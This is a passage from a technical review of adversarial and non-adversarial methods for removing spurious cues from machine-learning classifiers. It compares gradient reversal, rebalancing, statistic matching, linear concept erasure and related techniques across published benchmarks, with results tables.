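Their experiments drop the simplifying assumptions and use RoBERTa as the encoder. They measure how much a classifier f relies on the cue by its accuracy on the minority examples, where cue and label disagree:

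$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{minority})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})}\right|.$$

The clean classifier in the denominator is trained on examples that all have the same cue value. If it is right on 80% of the minority examples and f is right on 60%, the score is 0.25.

On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, the adversary lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two collections of tweets, it did not significantly reduce the score. On the synthetic data, where the task was to detect number words and the cue was sentence length, the score was zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training, so the adversary apparently created a reliance on the cue.

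The same work also qualifies Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion. A successful probe shows that the features contain the cue, but the classifier head may not use it. The probe may also be using core features that are correlated with the cue. If the label and cue agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the cue with 80% accuracy from features that contain only the label.

### Colour, object class and the cost of confusing them

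Training on ordinary data often pushes an adversary more strongly towards core features, because they improve its accuracy. Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues studied this in *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* (2022), using CIFAR-10S, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Five classes are 95% colour images, and the other five are 95% greyscale. The adversary has to tell colour from greyscale, and recognising the object would let it do so with 95% accuracy. Gradient reversal then makes the object harder to recognise.

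The adversary's errors support this explanation. Its accuracy fell below 50% on images that go against the pattern, such as a greyscale horse when most horses are in colour. It was apparently predicting the colour from the object. The table shows the main classifier's accuracy on images that fit the pattern and images that go against it.

| Method | Fits the pattern | Against the pattern | Average |
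|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 87.0% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Gradient reversal with masking | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Gradient reversal succeeded in narrowing the gap between the two groups, but mostly by making the classifier worse on the common images. The last row shows that this was unnecessary.

The masking in the last row selects which features the classifier may use for each image. Kurmi and colleagues compute which features raise the adversary's score for its prediction. If the prediction is correct, these features probably carry the colour, and the method blocks them. If it is wrong, they probably carry the object's class, and the classifier receives only these. Giving the adversary the label as well would mean it gains less from inferring the class from the features, and would avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from requiring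 independence outright.

Gradient reversal failed in another way on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and gender was the spurious cue. Accuracy on images that went against the usual link between the two rose only from 57.4% to 62.8%. With masking, it reached 83.3%.

Where the adversary is attached to the network also matters. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) added stripes to images of handwritten digits, with the angle of the stripes depending on the digit, and tested on digits without stripes. With adversaries attached to the second-to-last layer, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than the layer the adversary read, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary at the widest layer raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues speculate that compressing a wide layer mixes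 the cue with other features, so removing the cue afterwards also removes useful information. Their adversaries are linear and penalised in an unusual way, so the result may not carry over to ordinary gradient reversal.

### Side effects on ordinary data

In visual question answering, a network can often answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, because some answers are far more common than others for a given type of question. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, trained an adversary to predict the answer from the question's features alone. They used VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the most common answers differ between training and test data. For questions beginning "Is there a", about 90% of the training answers are "no", and the test data reverses this.

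For the first version of the benchmark, the next table compares accuracy on the changed test data with accuracy on held-out questions that follow the training pattern.

| Questions | Changed data, ordinary | Changed data, adversary | Training pattern, ordinary | Training pattern, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42.6% | 77.6% | 87.0% | 65.3% |
| Number | 14.2% | 13.2% | 40.1% | 33.0% |
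| Other | 42.7% | 27.0% | 56.4% | 37.2% |
| All | 37.9% | 45.7% | 65.8% | 46.9% |

The adversary raised overall accuracy on the changed data by 8 points and lowered it on ordinary data by 19. All of the gain came from yes-or-no questions. On other questions, the network lost some of the information in the wording about what kind of answer makes sense, so it answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture.

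Even the gain on yes-or-no questions is less convincing than it looks. Grand and Belinkov take it as a sign that the network had partly learned to answer without relying on the question's wording. Such a network should do about equally well whether or not the pattern is reversed, unless one set of questions happens to be harder. This one scored 12 points higher on the reversed set, which suggests that gradient reversal had gone too far and taught it to favour answers that were rare in training.

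On the second version of the benchmark, adversarial training at first did worse than ordinary training even on the changed data (36.3% against 38.8%). Accuracy on the changed data rose to 42.3% when the adversary was left out for the first 2,000 steps and the strength of the reversal was then raised over 4,000 more. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out data still fell from 67.8% to 56.9%. On the first version, delaying the adversary did not help, perhaps because the network learned the stronger pattern sooner.

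Studies disagree about the size of these losses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had earlier reported a drop of only 1 to 4 points on ordinary data, and Grand and Belinkov could not explain the difference. Both groups chose their settings by accuracy on the changed test data, which favours strong adversaries.

The hypothesis-only adversary of Belinkov and colleagues lowered accuracy on ordinary data by less than a point but left most of the cue in place. Their second method, which changed the features more, replaced some premises with random ones and trained the hypothesis encoder to make the original label harder to predict. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.3% on the ordinary test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on SNLI-hard, where a less biased model should have improved. One flaw is that a neutral hypothesis usually remains neutral when paired with a random premise, so the method penalises correct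 answers.

### Small perturbations and large cues

Norm-bounded adversarial training, in which the adversary makes small changes to the input, might seem to help against spurious cues as well. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that it can make classifiers rely on them more. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number y from features x with weights θ. If the adversary can change x by at most ε, measured by the norm ℓ_p, the worst-case loss is

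$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|y-\theta^{\top}x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_{q}\big)^2\Big],\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Training therefore penalises the size of the weights, measured by the dual norm, ℓ_q. This is the largest single weight for ℓ₁ attacks, the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ₂ attacks and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a core feature and a cue are equal in all the training data, so that either one predicts y. The table shows how far an attack with ε = 1 can shift the prediction.

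| The attack's limit applies to | Core feature only | Half the weight on each | Cue only, if it is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| The largest single change (ℓ∞) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under the first two limits, the adversary has to divide its budget between the features, so the model is safer if it uses both. Under the third, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount, so using a second feature of the same size doesn't protect the model. But if the cue takes larger values than the core feature, the model needs only a small weight on it, so the same attack does less harm. If the cue is imperfect, the model has to weigh this protection against less accurate predictions, and a larger ε makes the cue more worth using.

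A background fills much of a photograph, so small perturbations may disturb it less than an object's details. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 image classifiers trained with ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks of various sizes, along with ordinary ones. They measured how much accuracy fell when they put an object on a random background instead of one from another image of its class. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary classifiers. One network trained with strong ℓ₂ attacks lost 18.9% of its original accuracy, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ℓ∞ models had larger accuracy gaps between common and rare combinations of bird and background than ordinary classifiers did.

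Norm-bounded training also lowers accuracy in general, which could make such comparisons misleading, so Moayeri and colleagues checked two more datasets. On images with added noise or blur, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the loss on ordinary images. It fell by more than that on household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, which fits the explanation that the models had come to depend on typical surroundings.

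Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which ℓ∞ attacks reduce reliance on the cue. In their model, each feature is normally distributed around a positive or negative average, and its separability measures how far apart these two clusters are, relative to the noise. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data against it, train a second classifier on the result and test it on data where the cue is uninformative. Accuracy can rise in two situations:

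- The cue is only moderately correlated with the label.
- The correlation is strong, but the core feature is more separable than the cue.

If the correlation is strong and the cue is the more separable feature, both kinds of attack can lower accuracy.

To explain the second situation, suppose both features have the same noise, the core feature averages 2, and the cue averages 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts each by 0.1 removes 5% of the core feature's signal and 20% of the cue's, so the second classifier tends to rely less on the cue. An ℓ₂ attack shifts each feature in proportion to the first classifier's weight on it. The core feature always indicates the label and gets more weight relative to its signal, so the attack removes a larger share of its signal than of the cue's.

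This qualifies the result for ℓ∞ attacks but has little effect on the one for ℓ₂ attacks. It is based on linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features, and the theoretical curves use a very small attack (ε = 0.01). Wang, Pan and Wang got similar patterns when they perturbed the data at every training step. They did not test photographs, where separability is hard to measure, so we cannot yet use their conditions to predict which image classifiers would benefit.

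### Checks on a finished classifier

Each of these failures calls for a different test, and most of the tests need some examples with labels for the cue.

- For a surviving cue, train several new probes on the frozen features, including some that are more flexible than the adversary. Use new examples in which every combination of label and cue is equally common, so that a probe cannot succeed by reading the label. With 10,000 balanced test examples, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard error of half a point, so 56% is clearly above chance. A probe on an untrained encoder shows how much of the cue comes from the inputs themselves.
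- To find out whether the classifier uses the cue, change only the cue in the input and measure how the prediction moves. Where such edits are impossible, compare accuracy on the minority examples with that of a clean classifier, as in the score ψ.
- For damage to core features, apply the same adversarial training to a classifier that never used the cue. Any loss of accuracy is then a side effect. It also helps to report accuracy separately for examples that fit the pattern and examples that go against it, since a small gap can hide a loss on both.
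- For side effects on ordinary data, break the results down by type of question or class. Accuracy that is much higher on reversed data than on ordinary data points to overshoot.
- After norm-bounded training, exchange the backgrounds and compare the relative fall in accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy under small perturbations cannot replace this test. When Moayeri and colleagues gave the images in one dataset a slight tint that matched their class, and kept the tint at test, accuracy under attack went up.

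## Comparison with methods that use no adversary

Adversarial training requires training a second network and tuning a weight λ, and it may never converge. Several simpler methods use the same information, usually labels for the cue, and avoid most of these difficulties. An adversary is worth adding only if it outperforms them with the same data and equally careful tuning.

### Balancing the groups and retraining the last layer

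Group balancing gives every combination of label and cue the same total weight in training. In Colored MNIST, group DRO has its saddle point at the same equal weights, so its adversary offers no advantage over balancing. The adversary can help only if some groups are harder than others, so that equal weights leave one group with a higher loss.

Tiny groups make balancing difficult. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 photographs, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 photographs. Oversampling keeps all the data, but the network then trains on each of the 56 photographs about 62 times as often as on one from the largest group, and it may memorise them.

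Last-layer retraining, which Delzer and Bender include in their tests, freezes the encoder of an ordinary classifier and trains a new linear head on a small balanced set. This works if the encoder has learned the core feature and only the old head relied on the cue. However, the cue stays in the features, so a head trained later may use it again.

### Matching statistics

An adversary that reads the features estimates how much their distribution differs between, say, red and green images. We can also calculate a difference directly and add it to the encoder's loss. The simplest choice is the distance between the two average feature vectors. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares averages and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are:

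$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here a and a′ are the features of two random red images, and b and b′ are those of two random green ones. MMD is the largest difference between the red and green averages of any function in a certain class. It is like an adversary whose best response has a formula, so it can't lag behind the encoder.

In the previous section's code, the features are r and rs, where r is a random sign and s is the cue. Both features average zero for either cue value, so comparing averages misses the code. Their covariance is s, so CORAL, which compares covariances, detects it. But CORAL misses a code with three features, r₁, r₂ and r₁r₂s, because their averages and covariances are the same for both cue values. MMD with a Gaussian kernel detects both codes, given enough data.

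Even matching the groups' average features can help. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with group DRO and got a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as with an ordinary encoder (40.0%), and a probe could predict gender with 92.5% accuracy. When they also penalised the distance between men's and women's average features within each hair-colour class, the new head's worst-group accuracy rose to 64.1% and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%. They did not test an adversary that reads the features.

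### Linear erasure, as a game and in closed form

Linear erasure edits the features of a finished network so that linear classifiers cannot predict the cue from them. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) set this up as a game:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^{\top}Pz+b,\;s)\big].$$

One player picks a projection P that deletes a fixed number of dimensions from the features z, and the other fits a linear classifier to what remains. For squared error, the game has an exact solution. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues enlarge the set of projections to a convex set and alternate gradient steps. An exact solution guarantees that the best linear classifier does as badly as any such projection can make it. But the first player wants to maximise the loss, which is convex in P, so the usual theorems for convex-concave games do not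 show that training finds such a solution.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the search with a formula. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when the average features are the same for every cue value. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^{\top}z+b,\,s)\,\big|\,s\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[z\,|\,s]+b,\;s\big).$$

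If the average is the same for every s, the right side is the loss of a constant prediction. Among all linear edits that achieve this, theirs changes the features least in mean squared distance:

$$z'=z-W^{+}\Pi W\big(z-\mathbb{E}[z]\big).$$

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Π projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This method has no λ to tune and no iterative procedure that must converge. For a cue with two values, we can also solve the earlier game without gradient steps by deleting the direction between the two averages.

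The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Take the 200 images whose colour and label agree 90% of the time, and let the features be m = ±1 for the label and c = ±1 for the colour. LEACE leaves the single number m − 0.8c:

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Green | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The average is 0 for both colours, as guaranteed, but the sign of the number always gives the label, so it also gives the colour 90% of the time. This can happen because the guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. The guarantee also applies only to data with the same correlation. If all four groups are equally common at test, the averages become −0.8 for red and +0.8 for green, and a linear classifier can detect the colour again. We can avoid this by balancing the groups before computing the formula, which then deletes c and leaves m. Even then, the guarantee does not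 cover nonlinear classifiers.

None of the benchmarks below tests linear erasure against an adversary, so the case for it rests on this guarantee and its low cost.

### When the cue is labelled

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports an early large comparison, for which about 3,000 models were trained. In one test, the classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and the background colour was the cue. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data and how well a probe predicted the colour from the features.

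| Method | Accuracy, 90% correlation | Accuracy, 99% correlation | Probe, 90% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected network | 81% | 56% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 88% | 56% | 85% |
| One adversary (four versions) | 91–92% | 64–67% | 94–100% |
| One adversary per class | 82% | 55% | 100% |
| Split features, with an adversary | 71% | 51% | 100% |

A single adversary clearly improved accuracy, but the features still encoded colour. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the gains come mainly from the way the loss functions balance the groups. They could not test balancing alone, because every remedy in the study used an adversary. They also reported the best test result for each measure separately, so the accuracy and probe result in the same table row may come from different models. They dropped Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing because it remained unstable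 after an extensive search.

The missing comparison appears in Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used three datasets:

- Handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the cue is thin or thick strokes.
- Chest X-rays, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue is the patient's sex.
- Retinal scans, where the task is to detect deposits called drusen and the cue is an artificial image filter.

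Label and cue agreed in 95% of the training images. In the hardest test, they agreed in only 5%.

The adversary used gradient reversal. Rebalancing meant oversampling the rare groups. The other methods split the features into one part for the label and one for the cue, and penalised dependence between the parts. Distance correlation calculates this dependence from the distances between examples in a batch, and is zero only if the parts are independent. MINE trains a network T to estimate their mutual information:

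$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The encoder lowers this estimate while T raises it, so MINE is also a two-player game, although Müller and Berens list it separately from adversarial learning. The next table shows AUROC (called AUC above; 50% is chance) in the hardest test.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
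| Ordinary training | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversary | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 |
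| MMD, rebalanced | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 |

Adversarial training scored higher than ordinary training on all three datasets, but higher than rebalancing only on the retinal scans, where the gap was smaller than the spread between runs. On the X-rays, it scored 20 points lower than rebalancing, and adding the adversary to rebalancing lowered the score from 84% to 72%. The differences were smaller when the label and cue were uncorrelated in the test data. On the X-rays, ordinary training then scored 79%, adversarial training 83% and rebalancing 88%.

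Part of the reason may be a conflict within the training data. If label and cue agree in 95% of cases, predictions independent of the cue can be right at most 55% of the time, by the argument used earlier for the 200 images. The adversary's objective therefore conflicts with the label loss. Distance correlation has the same problem, because if one part of the features predicts the label, it cannot be independent of another part that predicts the cue. Rebalancing removes the conflict, and it raised the result for distance correlation from 49% to 85% on the X-rays.

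Results at other correlation strengths fit this explanation. On the X-rays, the adversary deteriorated when the correlation exceeded 90%, but with rebalancing it stayed stable up to 98%. MINE did well without rebalancing, which doesn't fit. An adversary that also receives the label would avoid the conflict too, but Müller and Berens did not test one.

They also measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour probe could predict the cue from the features used for the label, on balanced data where guessing gives 50%. The table shows this accuracy and how many minutes training took to converge on one graphics processor.

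| Method | Cue, digits | Cue, X-rays | Cue, retina | Minutes (digits, X-rays, retina) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% | 1, 6, 5 |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% | 1, 2, 6 |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% | 10, 19, 11 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 55% | 61% | 65% | 3, 8, 12 |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% | 6, 14, 11 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% | 3, 3, 10 |
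| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% | 501, 52, 76 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 52% | 50% | 54% | 103, 23, 63 |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% | 11, 5, 9 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% | 1, 1, 7 |

Rebalancing protects the classifier but leaves much of the cue in the features. Adding the adversary removes more of it on every dataset, which matters if other people will train new heads on the features. But distance correlation with rebalancing removed still more of the cue, gave better predictions, and took no longer to train. MINE was about as good at removing the cue but took over eight hours on the digits.

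The poor results for MMD are weak evidence against statistic matching in general. Müller and Berens used it to make the label part and the cue part of the features have the same distribution. This does not make the two parts independent, since the penalty would be zero even if they were identical copies. MMD is normally used to compare the features of images with different cue values.

Müller and Berens chose the settings separately for each method and dataset, and do not describe a common search budget. The adversary might have done better on the X-rays with better tuning, so the gap between it and distance correlation is uncertain. Tuning is less likely to explain the success of rebalancing, which has no adversary weight.

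### When only the environments are known

If nobody has labelled the cue but the data comes from several environments, an adversary can try to predict the environment from the features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared this approach with simpler ones on seven image datasets, using a test suite called DomainBed. They tried each method with 20 random settings per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy on unseen environments for three ways of choosing among the settings.

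| Method | Validation data from the training environments | Each training environment held out in turn | Validation data from the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Adversary | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Adversary, given the label | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
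| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

Both adversarial methods did slightly worse than ordinary training in every column, and no method beat it by more than a point. How the settings were chosen mattered more than the method, and it also affected the stability of adversarial training. On rotated digits, adversarial training reached 98% when settings were chosen using validation data from the training environments, but 89.1 ± 5.5% when they were chosen by holding out one environment at a time. Ordinary training stayed at 98% in both cases.

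Most of these datasets vary the style of the image, such as photographs and cartoons, and contain no planted cue. Colored MNIST is the exception, and it shows why an adversary can fail even if training goes well. Red and green are equally common in every environment, so colour alone does not reveal the environment, and training against the adversary does not push the encoder to discard colour. Colour does reveal the environment to an adversary that also receives the label. With validation data from the test environment, accuracy was 58.5% for ordinary training, 58.3% for the plain adversary, 62.0% for the adversary that received the label and 70.2% for invariant risk minimisation. With validation data from the training environments, all four methods scored about 52%.

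Later benchmarks have not overturned this result. Delzer and Bender list several from 2021 to 2024 with mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. Results for the specialised methods were more favourable in the medical benchmark by Müller and Berens because it uses a strong, labelled cue and tests the methods with the correlation reversed. Even in that benchmark, the methods brought no substantial gain at moderate correlations, up to 85% on the digits.

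### When counterparts are available

Image generators can now make counterparts for photographs cheaply. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use them as follows:

1. Cut out the object in each training photograph and generate four new backgrounds for it.
2. Train the encoder to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds.
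3. Train the whole classifier, first with equal weights on all groups and then with group DRO.

The new images form invariance pairs, since only the background changes. On Waterbirds, two of the four new backgrounds are land and two are water. If all the generated images are usable, the share of birds on their typical background falls from 95% to 59%. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
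|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| New backgrounds, then group DRO | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

Using the new backgrounds clearly beat last-layer retraining only on MetaShift, which tests recognition of cats and dogs in unfamiliar settings. Last-layer retraining did better than group DRO on all three datasets, but it may have had an advantage on MetaShift and NICO++. It normally trains the new head on validation data, which in those two datasets comes from the same new settings as the test images.

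The experiments don't show whether the adversary in step 3 is useful, because Yadav and colleagues did not try keeping the weights equal throughout. Removing the initial phase of equal weights lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 87.7%, which suggests that the adversary does harm if it starts too early.

Delzer and Bender also found counterparts useful when data is scarce. The most consistent method in their tests was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited examples to the training data, using a program that looks for small changes that flip the classifier's decision. The edited examples depend on the current classifier, as an adversary's would, but no second player trains against it.

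For text, neither Juneja and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues compared a trained generator with an equal number of fixed counterparts, so we can't tell how much the game itself adds.

### When nothing is known in advance

Without labels for the cue, environments or counterparts, a method has to infer where the cue fails. Just Train Twice does this by training an ordinary classifier and then training a second one with more weight on the first one's errors. *Automatic feature reweighting* applies a similar idea to the last layer only. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) groups examples by how their features cluster, transforms the features and trains a new classifier on a balanced sample. Its comparison gives these worst-group accuracies:

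| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |

The adversary of Creager and colleagues, which creates environments, scored lower on Waterbirds and CivilComments than all three methods do here. But the two studies are not comparable, because ordinary training also scored 12 points lower on Waterbirds in their experiments than in the ones reported here, a gap larger than many of the differences between methods.

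The learning rate alone can cause gaps of this size. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in ordinary training on a version of Colored MNIST where colour and label disagree in 2.5% of the training images. Balanced test accuracy differed between the best and worst learning rates by about 4 points for a small fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for the larger ResNet50.

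They explain this by how confident the network becomes. Networks tend to learn the cue first, and with a large learning rate their outputs quickly grow extreme. Suppose 95% of examples fit the cue, and the network follows it, predicting each label with a logit of size k. The loss is log(1 + e^−k) on an example that fits and log(1 + e^k) on one that doesn't. The 5% that don't fit make up 18% of the total loss at k = 1 and 98% at k = 5. The network's errors thus shift the weight towards these rare examples, much as a weighting adversary would.

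Barsbey and colleagues did not compare large learning rates with adversarial training. They also assume that the core feature predicts every training label correctly. With noisy labels, the confident errors would include mislabelled examples, which are also a problem for adversaries that weight examples individually. Still, their result means that any advantage of adversarial training over ordinary training is hard to interpret unless the researchers tuned the learning rate for both.
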